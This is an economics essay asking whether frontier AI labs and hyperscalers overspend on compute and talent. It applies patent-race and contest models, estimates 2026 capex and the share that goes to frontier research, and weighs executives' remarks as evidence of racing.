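# Is frontier AI spending on compute and talent a socially excessive race?

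## What would count as too much spending, and what patent-race theory predicts

Between 2023 and 2026, the largest technology companies and AI laboratories increased their spending on data centres, chips, model training and researchers at a pace with few precedents. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, ranks the build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history. People disagree about whether the money is well spent, and they often mean different things by that. Investors want to know whether the shares are worth their price, and central bankers worry about defaults. Economists of innovation have the narrower concern that firms chasing the same prize can together spend more than the result is worth to society, even if each spends sensibly given what the others are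 doing. The theory behind that concern dates from around 1980, when economists modelled firms racing for a patent. In a less famous part of the theory, firms spend too little because customers and imitators get most of the benefit of research.

Three kinds of company matter here. Frontier labs, usually taken to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable AI models. They pay researchers and buy or rent R&D compute, which is the computing used to develop models (experiments and training) rather than to serve customers. Hyperscalers build and rent out computing on the largest scale. They are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their AI spending is mainly capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A large part of that capex goes to chip suppliers, of which Nvidia is the best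 known. The groups overlap, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Meta is both a frontier lab and a hyperscaler. One company's spending is often another's revenue, so adding up their budgets does not give the cost to society.

One reason to suspect a race is that the major hyperscalers appear to believe only a handful of players will dominate. Fortune (2026), reporting on a BIS warning, described all of them as making the same bet at the same time, based on that view. A firm that believes this has a reason to spend that depends little on how many customers it has this year. Whether the spending is excessive is a separate question, and answering it requires a definition of "excessive".

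### Excessive, unprofitable and mispriced

Spending is socially excessive when the last dollar spent yields society less than a dollar of benefit. Society here includes the firms and their shareholders, customers, workers, imitators, and people with no part in the trade. The last dollar can yield much less than the average one. Suppose a first $100bn of research yields benefits worth $200bn, and a second $100bn adds $60bn. The whole programme returns $260bn on $200bn, but society would have been $40bn better off stopping after the first $100bn.

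The benefits in this definition are those expected when the firm decides to invest, so the outcome alone does not show whether the investment was excessive. The costs are real resources, such as electricity, factory capacity, and engineers' hours, that could have gone into something else. A transfer, which moves wealth from one party to another without using up real resources, does not count as a cost. If a lab doubles a researcher's pay to keep her from leaving for a rival and she goes on doing the same work, the raise moves money from the lab to her with no loss to society.

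Spending can be unprofitable without being socially excessive. The private return on an investment is what the investing firm earns, and the social return is the total gain to everyone, including that firm. Spending is unprofitable when the private return is less than the cost. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025), nineteenth-century railways and the twentieth-century internet were transformational but also brought vast overinvestment and large falls in share prices. This is overinvestment from the shareholders' point of view. A railway that ruins its investors can still carry freight, and the investors' returns don't include what shippers save. Heavy losses at AI companies would therefore not prove that society had overspent.

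A profitable lab could still be spending too much from society's point of view. If it spends $10bn to win $12bn of business from an equally good competitor, its owners make money, but it has used up $10bn of resources and the only benefit to society is whatever customers gained by switching.

Mispricing concerns shares and bonds, which are claims on the income from the spending. If a buyer pays twice what a share is worth, the buyer's loss is a transfer to the seller. Society loses indirectly, when inflated prices make finance so cheap that firms build things they otherwise wouldn't. So we can't tell just from whether a company's shares are overpriced whether it is spending the right amount or is in a wasteful race.

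### How a patent race produces too much research

A patent race is a contest in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to finish takes the whole reward. *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between n identical firms that each pay a sum x at the start. Each firm's completion date is random, but paying more raises h(x), the rate at which success may arrive at any moment. A firm's chance of being the eventual winner is its own h(x) divided by the sum of every firm's h(x), so a firm that spends more raises its own chance and lowers its rivals'.

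In this race, an extra dollar of a firm's spending brings forward the expected date of the invention, which benefits society. It also lowers every rival's chance of winning, which benefits only the firm. Because each firm ignores this harm to its rivals, a given number of firms will each spend more than would be best for all of them together. Free entry adds a further inefficiency because too many firms join. In Loury's main case, they keep joining until expected profit falls to zero. These results assume that the prize is worth the same to the winner as to society. Without that assumption, firms may spend too little instead of too much.

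*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), a reply to Loury, changed one assumption about cost. Firms pay a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost until somebody wins, rather than paying everything up front as in Loury's model. They still overspend, but each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows, whereas in Loury's model it spends less. Intuitively, when a firm pays up front, each new rival lowers its chance of winning, so it risks less money. With running costs, more rivals reduce the value of still being in the race tomorrow, which raises the gain from winning today.

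AI development has both kinds of cost. A data centre resembles Loury's upfront payment, while salaries and rented computing resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012), patents protect the winner imperfectly and the loser earns something by imitation. The size of those earnings helps determine whether a racing firm responds to a rival's effort by spending more or less. A lab may therefore be racing even if it cuts back when a rival pulls ahead instead of matching the rival's budget.

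Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum. Firms in their model can do research too fast while also taking too little risk. But competition in selling the current product lowers innovation compared with monopoly, so a market with many rivals has pressures both to raise and to lower innovation.

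### Business stealing and uncaptured benefit

Business stealing, the part of a firm's gain that is only a rival's loss, drives overspending. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) studies it in ordinary markets, where each new firm pays a set-up cost and then takes some sales from existing firms. Those sales are income to the new firm but mostly a transfer from society's point of view, and society still bears the set-up cost. In the paper's simplest example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best.

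The loss in those two cases is smaller than the number of firms suggests, at about 7.8 and 3.8 per cent of the largest benefit the market could yield before set-up costs. Mankiw and Whinston also considered a harsher case, in which the firms behave as a cartel and never undercut each other. An extra firm then adds no output, and firms keep entering until their set-up costs use up the entire monopoly profit. This is rent dissipation, in which competitors use up a prize's value by spending to win it.

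Uncaptured benefit, meaning gains to customers, imitators and others that the investing firm isn't paid for, works against all this. Mankiw and Whinston found that when buyers value variety, a new firm creates some benefit that it cannot collect in its price, so a market can end up with too few firms. For AI, much depends on how alike the models are. A fifth chatbot that does what the other four do takes most of its income from them, while a model that can do a job no other model can do creates a benefit that its developer only partly collects, with the rest going to its users.

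The captured share, written φ below, is the fraction of the total value created by AI development that goes to the developers as a group. Nordhaus (2004) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that producers captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate for the postwar period as about 2.2 per cent.

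Business stealing causes less excess innovation than commentators sometimes claim. Tjai, in the student commentary *The Economics Behind the AI Boom*, argues that AI firms innovate too much because each ignores the profits that its new models destroy. Denicolò and Zanchettin (2014), in *What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?*, refute this common argument for the standard growth models that economists usually cite in support of it.

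In a made-up example, an established developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $6. A newcomer finds a way to do the task for $3 and charges $6, just low enough to shut the old developer out. The old developer loses its $4 margin on every task. Customers gain that $4, plus a little more because they now buy more tasks. The newcomer's $3 margin comes entirely from its lower cost, not from the old developer's profit, so the old developer's loss is no reason to think that the research was excessive.

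Denicolò and Zanchettin trace overinvestment to other sources. In some models, one source is that firms with market power pay researchers less than the same people would be worth making products, so research looks cheaper than it is. The most relevant source is what they call the congestion or winner-takes-all effect, in which one firm's research lowers its competitors' chance of success or raises what they must pay for the same chance. This effect disappears when returns to research are constant, so that doubling a firm's effort doubles its rate of discovery however much its competitors are doing.

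I

n AI this narrows the charge considerably. A lab that makes a rival's model obsolete by releasing a much better one has not wasted anything by doing so. The waste lies in spending that changes only which lab gets there, or that gets there a few weeks earlier at a cost greater than those weeks are worth.

### A prize of fixed size

Take four identical firms that compete for a prize of $400bn, each with a chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. If one firm spends x and all four together spend X, in billions, that firm's expected profit is

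400 · x/X − x.

One more dollar of spending raises a firm's expected winnings by 400 · (X − x)/X², and the firm stops adding dollars when this gain falls to one dollar. Since the firms are identical, x is a quarter of X, and the condition becomes 400 · (3/4)/X = 1. Total spending is therefore $300bn, or $75bn per firm. Each firm wins $100bn on average, which leaves $25bn after subtracting its spending.

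Four firms together spend three quarters of the prize's value trying to win it. With n firms the share is (n − 1)/n, so two firms would spend half and ten would spend nine tenths.

Each firm is maximizing its expected profit given what the others spend. If the other three spend $75bn each, a firm that also spends $75bn expects a profit of $25bn, compared with about $23.1bn if it spends $100bn and about $22.7bn if it spends $50bn. Yet all four would do better at half the budget. At $37.5bn each, they would have the same one-in-four chance of winning and an expected profit of $62.5bn apiece. But if the others held to $37.5bn, any one firm could raise its expected profit to about $88bn by spending $100bn, so a promise to hold back would be hard to rely on without somebody to enforce it.

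If four firms each spend $75bn and three of them raise their combined spending by a dollar, the fourth firm's best response is to cut its own spending by about 33 cents, not to match the increase.

How much of the $300bn is waste depends on what the spending achieves besides determining who wins. The least favourable assumption about AI research is that the $400bn of value would exist anyway and the contest decides only who owns it. In that case, nearly all of the spending is waste.

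### A prize that grows with spending

Suppose instead that total spending X creates a total value of A√X, where the constant A represents how productive the research is. Returns diminish, so four times the spending gives twice the value. The developers together capture a share φ of that value and divide it in proportion to their spending. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this kind of model, includes a similar arrangement called cooperative production, in which people produce something jointly and each takes a share that depends on everyone's effort.

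The efficient level of spending maximizes A√X − X. An extra dollar adds A/(2√X) of value, and setting that equal to one gives √X = A/2, so the efficient level is A²/4.

A single firm that spends x looks at a different sum. Its profit is

φA√X · x/X − x, which simplifies to φA · x/√X − x.

When the firm raises x, it also raises X. Taking both into account, it stops where

φA · [1/√X − x/(2X√X)] = 1.

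With n identical firms, x = X/n. Substituting that in and rearranging gives √X = φA(1 − 1/(2n)). Dividing by A/2 and squaring gives the ratio of actual to efficient spending:

[2φ(1 − 1/(2n))]².

For four firms, the expression in brackets is 1.75φ. The table shows the results for four values of the captured share. The middle columns break down the effect of the last dollar a firm spends, which brings that firm exactly one dollar in every row.

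| Captured share φ | Spending as a multiple of the efficient level | Rivals' loss from the last dollar | Uncaptured gain from the last dollar | Society's gain from the last dollar | Net benefit as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | $0.43 | $0 | $0.57 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | $0.43 | $0.24 | $0.82 | 95% |
| 0.57 | 1.0 | $0.43 | $0.43 | $1.00 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | $0.43 | $0.86 | $1.43 | 91% |

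Business stealing is 43 cents on the last dollar in every row. The rows differ in how much customers and others gain without paying for it. At φ = 1 there is no such gain, and the last dollar yields society only 57 cents. At φ = 0.4 the gain is twice the rivals' loss, and the firms spend far too little. The gain and the loss are equal at φ = 4/7, or about 0.57. Four firms can therefore be in a race, each taking business from the others with its last dollar, and still spend too little.

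The harm from overspending is not proportional to the excess. In this example, spending 1.5 times the efficient level reduces the achievable net benefit to society by 5 per cent, while spending three times the efficient level reduces it by more than half.

Profits do not indicate whether developers are spending too much or too little. In every row, their combined revenue is 8/7 of their spending, so they earn about 14 per cent over cost whether they spend three times the efficient amount or half of it.

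The effect of adding firms depends on φ. A lone developer would spend φ² times the efficient level, which is the efficient amount when φ = 1 but only 16 per cent of it when φ = 0.4. Going from one firm to four creates a large excess when φ = 1. When φ = 0.4, it raises spending from 16 to 49 per cent of the efficient level, so rivalry makes up part of the shortfall.

All of this is an illustration, with no measurement of AI in it, and several assumptions drive the numbers. The square root is probably the most important. If value grows as X to the power β, where the square root is the case β = 0.5, the ratio of actual to efficient spending becomes

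[φ(1 − (1 − β)/n)/β]^(1/(1 − β)).

If there are still four firms and the captured share is still 0.7, the firms spend about 2.5 times the efficient amount when β = 0.3, where extra spending soon stops achieving much, and about 0.8 times that amount when β = 0.7. As β approaches zero, the example becomes the fixed-prize case. As β approaches one, returns become constant and overspending disappears for any captured share below one, which agrees with Denicolò and Zanchettin's point about congestion. So people may disagree about whether AI labs overspend because they disagree about how fast the returns to more research are falling.

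The example also treats every dollar as a real cost to society. If 30 cents of each dollar were a transfer, such as a chip supplier's profit margin or a bonus for someone who would have done the same work anyway, the cost to society would be lower and the efficient level of spending would be higher. At φ = 1, the ratio would drop from 3.1 to 1.5.

The model also simplifies by dividing the captured value strictly in proportion to spending. If a slight lead won most of the customers, an extra dollar of spending would earn more, and firms would spend more. The captured share would also probably fall as firms enter, because more sellers usually means lower prices, which leave customers with more of the value. The model further assumes that firms are identical, know A, and harm no one outside the industry.

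Published estimates differ on whether spending is too high or too low. *The AI investment race* estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, while Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, estimate that the optimal amount of R&D in general is at least two to four times the actual amount.

### What a race, a large market and a bubble each predict

The AI build-out can be read as a race, a response to a large market, or a bubble. On the large-market reading, demand for AI will be big enough to pay for the data centres and research, and firms would spend roughly as much if they had no rivals. On the bubble reading, investors expect too much, and firms spend freely because they can raise money cheaply. All three readings can be true at once, since firms can race for a large market while investors overpay for their shares.

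The facts people cite most often therefore fit more than one explanation. When all the hyperscalers raise their capex in the same year, they may be reacting to each other, to the same surge in orders, or to the same enthusiasm among investors. A better test is whether one firm changes its plans after news about a rival that contains no information about demand. Very high pay also has several possible explanations. A researcher may be expensive because her work is worth a great deal to customers, because losing her would help a competitor, or because her employer is paying in overvalued shares.

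The way firms finance AI investment is weaker evidence of overspending than it appears. A bulletin from the BIS (2026) reported in January that firms would have to turn from operating cash flow to debt to fund their planned investment, and that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets. That gap could mean that shareholders are too optimistic and lenders are realistic. It could also arise in a race that only a few firms will win, because shareholders collect the winnings while lenders get back at most their loan with interest.

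Circular financing is just as hard to interpret. In these deals, a supplier or cloud firm invests in a customer that spends the money on the investor's products. *The AI investment race* treats such deals, along with debt, as ways for a racing firm to commit early, although they also look like a symptom of a bubble.

Revenue can do more to distinguish the readings. A long shortfall would count heavily against the large-market reading. Strong revenue would weaken the case for a bubble but not the case for a race, since racing firms can cover their costs however excessive their spending is.

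| Evidence | If it is a race | If it is a large market | If it is a bubble | Cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to rivals | A firm changes its spending, up or down, when a rival's plans change and demand does not | Spending follows orders and usage | Spending follows share prices and the ease of raising money | All firms raise their budgets in the same year |
| Duplication | Labs repeat each other's research in secret for leads that do not last | Similar systems serve different customers or add needed capacity | Investors fund weak imitators of the leading labs | Several labs release similar models |
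| Pay | Offers jump when a rival might hire the person, and exceed what the person adds to total output | Pay follows what the person's work is worth to customers | Pay comes largely in shares and falls when share prices do | Pay is very high |
| Revenue | Revenue may cover the spending even when the spending is excessive | Revenue grows enough to cover the spending | Revenue keeps falling short of the forecasts behind share prices | Revenue grows fast from a small base |
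| Share prices | Good news for one developer lowers the value of its rivals | Later earnings bear out the high prices | Prices exceed what any reasonable earnings forecast supports | Valuations are high |
| Financing | Firms borrow in order to commit before their rivals do | Firms pay from cash flow, or borrow against firm customer contracts | Lenders stop asking how borrowers will repay | Debt rises and circular deals multiply |

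## Measuring what is spent and how much of it belongs to the race

The usual measure of AI spending is the combined capex of the largest hyperscalers. These are listed companies that report capex every quarter, so it is better documented than most of what the labs publish about themselves. But it includes warehouses and advertising systems as well as frontier research, and it leaves out some of the computing the labs use.

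### Capex from 2022 to 2027

The annual figures for 2022 to 2025 are from Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), which takes them from company filings. For 2026, Microsoft's quarterly figure is from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), Oracle's forecast is from Wachter and Wachter, and the rest are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which covers four of the firms. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

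| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Whole of 2026 (guidance or forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 78.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | – | about 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | over 210 (without Oracle) | 720–740 (without Oracle) |

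Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 per cent in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, four firms spent nearly as much as all five had in the whole of 2024. Their guidance for 2026 was at least $640bn in January and $720–745bn in July. It fell slightly in October, when Microsoft cut its figure by $5bn because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

No firm had given a figure for its 2027 spending by the end of October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. In June, Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090bn for all five, basing each firm's figure on its signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth.

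The five firms' capex rose from 0.6 per cent of US GDP in 2022 to 1.2 per cent in 2025. Wachter and Wachter's forecast of $755bn for 2026 comes to 2.4 per cent. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent. The five firms' capex also rose from 3.3 per cent of US private fixed investment (buildings, equipment and software) in 2022 to 7.1 per cent in 2025, and the forecast implies almost 14 per cent in 2026.

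These ratios overstate investment in the US, because the firms report worldwide capex and some of their data centres are abroad. If a quarter of the money went abroad (a hypothetical figure), the 2026 share of GDP would be 1.8 per cent instead of 2.4, which is still above the telecommunications peak.

### What capex includes and leaves out

Part of the capex is unrelated to AI. Amazon's capex pays for warehouses, robots and low-orbit satellites as well as data centres. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1bn of the company's $78.7bn capex in the third quarter, or 65 per cent. (Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73 per cent, perhaps because he divides by a narrower total.) AWS also runs many ordinary websites and databases, so not all of its capex is for AI.

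A rough way to remove non-AI spending is to assume that, without the boom, the firms would have kept spending what they spent before it. The five firms spent $155bn in 2022 and are on course for about $795bn in 2026, which leaves about $640bn, or 80 per cent, as AI spending. That estimate could be too low, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, or too high, because spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services has presumably grown since. Wachter and Wachter make the opposite simplification in their model and count the entire $155bn as AI investment, though they acknowledge that some of it was not.

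Capex also leaves out computing that a firm has agreed to pay for but has not yet received. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres, rose from $92.7bn in June 2025 to $196.6bn in March 2026. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924bn of future purchase commitments, more than four years of its capex at the current rate, plus $152bn of leases that had not begun and other obligations. Some of the $924bn is for energy, and some is for equipment that Alphabet intends to sell. Meta has taken a 20 per cent share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41bn, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

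Adding these commitments to this year's capex would count many of them twice, because they will appear again as capex or rental payments in later years. They are better evidence about spending in 2027 and beyond, when a firm that wanted to slow down would still owe much of the money.

Oracle is a special case, because some of its customers pay for chips in advance or supply the chips themselves. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing in Oracle's data centres at the peak of its build-out will be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its capex suggests.

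### Counting the same servers twice

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud firms. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, OpenAI spent $16.3bn on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend about $50bn on compute in 2026. The cloud firms buy the servers with their own capex, so adding OpenAI's $50bn to the hyperscalers' total counts the same machines twice, once when Microsoft or Oracle buys them and again when OpenAI rents them.

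The same applies to Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers and to Anthropic's expected spending. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend $895bn in the coming years. Most of that will go on infrastructure, much of which Anthropic's suppliers will pay for first.

The capex of some firms outside the five does need to be added. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. When Microsoft rents servers from CoreWeave, it records the rent as an operating expense, so CoreWeave's purchases do not appear in Microsoft's capex. The frontier lab xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, also builds its own data centres. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of xAI and four neoclouds at about $40bn in 2025 and forecast about $95bn in 2026. They leave out two other data-centre owners, Applied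 Digital and Hut 8, because a hyperscaler that leases from them may already record the building as its own asset.

Ownership of a data centre is a poor guide to who uses it. SpaceX's frontier lab built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for its own models and trained them there. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a competitor, along with part of a second site, for $1.25bn a month.

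### Different definitions of capex

US accounting rules do not define capital expenditure, so firms choose what to include. Meta adds repayments on certain long leases to its purchases of buildings and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report cash purchases, and Microsoft's figure also includes cash paid for some leases.

The firms' reporting periods also differ. Microsoft's figure for 2025 in the table covers July 2024 to June 2025, whereas its guidance for 2026 covers the calendar year. The increase from $65bn to $170bn therefore reflects 18 months of growth rather than 12. Microsoft's quarterly figures and growth rates imply that it spent a little over $80bn in calendar 2025.

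Such choices can change a total noticeably. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250bn in 2024, about 14 per cent more than the $219bn in the table. Most of the gap probably comes from leases and Microsoft's accounting year. Wachter and Wachter consider the remaining differences between definitions small compared with the growth in spending. That is fair for the trend, but 14 per cent is a lot when estimating spending in a single year.

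Capex also records the full price of a server in the year of purchase, even though the server lasts several years. Servers bought for $60bn cost $10bn a year if they last six years and $15bn a year if they last four. Microsoft and Alphabet both raised their assumed server life from four years to six, Microsoft from its 2023 financial year and Alphabet from January 2023. Amazon reached six in 2024, then went back to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. These revisions change reported profits but not capex. They still matter for comparing what hyperscalers spend on hardware with what labs pay to use it.

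### How much of the computing the frontier labs use

Even after these corrections, most of the capex does not pay for developing frontier models. Meta also uses its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements on its social networks, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier labs had at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip.

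| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The quality of the evidence varies a great deal between labs. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used that figure and the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling to estimate how many chips OpenAI had. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

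The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on how each parent company divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch AI assigns 46 per cent of Google's working AI chips to DeepMind (range 32 to 67 per cent) and 52 per cent of Meta's chips to its lab (range 33 to 81 per cent). It calls the assumption behind the Meta figure "pretty rough".

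The medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some were still in transit or waiting to be installed. If chips take three months to go into service, 16 million were working and the labs had 38 per cent of them. If they take six months, 12 million were working and the labs had 51 per cent. The labs' share of all 20 million is 31 per cent. Epoch AI concluded that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing.

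The hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a much larger share, 71 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's ownership data at the end of 2025. The chips that the frontier labs don't use run recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, image generators, and software for biology and robotics.

The labs' share is probably rising. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433m in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

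Labs also use much of their computing to answer customers' questions. OpenAI used about half of its computing for R&D in 2025. Serving a customer who wants the product is ordinary production, even if the customer came from a rival.

### Supplier profit and scarce chips

Part of the price of a chip is the supplier's profit, which is a transfer. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8bn for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so making its products cost about a quarter of what it charged for them. The gross margin overstates the transfer, because Nvidia's engineers and other staff are a real cost. After those expenses, operating income was $77.5bn, or 67 cents on each dollar of sales. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72 per cent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

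The transfer is a much smaller share of total capex, since hyperscalers also buy land, buildings, power equipment and chips from other makers. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $60.1bn in the quarter. At an operating margin of 67 per cent, those sales produced about $40bn of operating profit, or 19 per cent of the $210bn that the four largest hyperscalers spent on capex. This share is approximate because the quarters differ by a few weeks and Nvidia's hyperscale customers may include companies other than those four.

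Nvidia's suppliers also make profits, which appear in Nvidia's accounts as costs. Memory makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so higher memory prices raise capex without adding computing capacity. When Meta raised its 2026 guidance by $10bn in April, it attributed part of the increase to higher component prices.

The objection to subtracting supplier profit is that chips are scarce. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If the factory can easily make another, a lab that buys one uses up $10,000 of society's resources, and the other $30,000 is a transfer to the chip maker. But if the factory is at full capacity, the lab's purchase takes the chip from another buyer. If a drug company would have paid $39,000 for it, the cost to society is roughly $39,000 of lost drug research.

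There is good evidence that chips were scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that supply was tight and that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year. In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply.

Even so, the full price probably overstates the cost. The next bidder for the chip may be another frontier lab, whose bid includes the profit it hopes to take from competitors, and society does not lose that profit if the bid fails. Price is also a better guide to the cost of one chip than to the cost of six million. If the five labs gave up all their chips at once, the price would collapse and many of the chips would go to uses worth far less than $40,000. Scarcity also eases as factories expand. Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279bn to $390bn, so a lab ordering chips for 2028 will partly be paying for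 additional ones. Most of the price may therefore be a real cost over a single year, but over several years more of the supplier's profit is a transfer.

### From $730bn to the cost of frontier research

The calculation below starts from the middle of the four firms' guidance for 2026 and estimates the resources that go into developing frontier models. The low case uses the less expensive end of every assumption, and the high case uses the more expensive end.

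| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms' capex | $730bn | $730bn | $730bn |
| Add Oracle ($65bn), xAI and neoclouds ($95bn) | $890bn | $890bn | $890bn |
| Keep the AI share (70%, 80%, 90%) | $623bn | $712bn | $801bn |
| Keep the share for frontier labs (40%, 55%, 70%) | $249bn | $392bn | $561bn |
| Keep the share for R&D (40%, 50%, 60%) | $100bn | $196bn | $336bn |
| Subtract supplier profit (40%, 30%, 0%) | $60bn | $137bn | $336bn |

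The AI share of the five firms' total spending is 80 per cent, plus or minus ten percentage points. This is the share that remains after subtracting their 2022 level of spending.

The 38 per cent above is the five labs' share of the world's AI computing. The firms in this calculation own perhaps four fifths of that computing and house nearly everything the labs use, so the labs' share of these firms' computing was about 48 per cent at the end of 2025. The same adjustment raises the estimates of 31 and 51 per cent to 39 and 64. The central and high cases use slightly higher shares because OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing is growing faster than the total.

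OpenAI's R&D share for 2025 is applied to all five labs. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research, but rapid growth in customers may have lowered the share at both companies since.

Nvidia's profit equals 19 per cent of all capex, or about 24 per cent of the AI part. The central case subtracts 30 per cent for supplier profit, to allow for memory makers and others. The high case assumes the scarcity argument is entirely correct and subtracts no supplier profit.

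The central estimate of $137bn is about 19 per cent of the headline $730bn. The estimate would reach either end of the full range, $60bn or $336bn, only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more likely range is about $90bn to $220bn. Leaving supplier profit in would raise the central estimate to $196bn, so how it is treated accounts for a large part of the uncertainty.

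The labs' own bills provide a check. OpenAI planned to spend $50bn on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent about $3bn in the first quarter, planned about $6bn for the second and spent nearly $10bn in the third, so $12bn in the fourth would bring its total for the year to $31bn. If half of the combined $81bn goes to R&D, the two labs spend about $40bn on it. They had 48 per cent of the five labs' computing at the end of 2025, so scaling up in proportion gives about $85bn for all five.

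That is less than half of the $196bn in the table before subtracting supplier profit, but the bills cover one year's use of the machines, while capex pays for several years' use. Some machines bought in 2026 will not start work until 2027, and a chip bought for research can also serve customers later. Capex better measures the resources the build-out absorbs in 2026, while the bills better measure those the research itself uses.

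Neither figure includes researchers' pay or data. In 2025, compute accounted for only about $8bn of OpenAI's $19bn in R&D expenses.

Both figures are upper limits on what labs could be wasting by duplicating each other's work or paying too much for a short lead, and a good part of the spending may be worth the cost. The hyperscalers may also be racing each other to sign up cloud customers by building data centres before the demand arrives. If so, some of the remaining capex is race spending too, though it is meant for selling computing rather than developing models.

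## Testing whether firms spend because their rivals do

Each of these firms would spend heavily on AI even if it had no rivals. The firms are in a race if they spend more, or sooner, because of what their rivals are doing or might do. The evidence for a race is mostly executives' remarks and budgets that rise together, and both are weaker evidence than they seem.

### What executives have said

The best-known remark comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be "out of position". *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta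 ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) quotes the passage at length.

He was worried about when a technology would arrive, and he named no competitor. A firm with no rivals would also lose income by being two years late. But it could catch up without hurrying, so "out of position" suggests that he had other firms in mind.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, made a similar remark on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024. When an analyst asked whether the industry might overbuild in the following year, he answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting (Alphabet, 2024). His main reason was that Alphabet could use spare data centres elsewhere in its business, which would be true even without rivals. But he added that failing to invest "to be at the front" had much more significant downsides, which does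 concern rivals.

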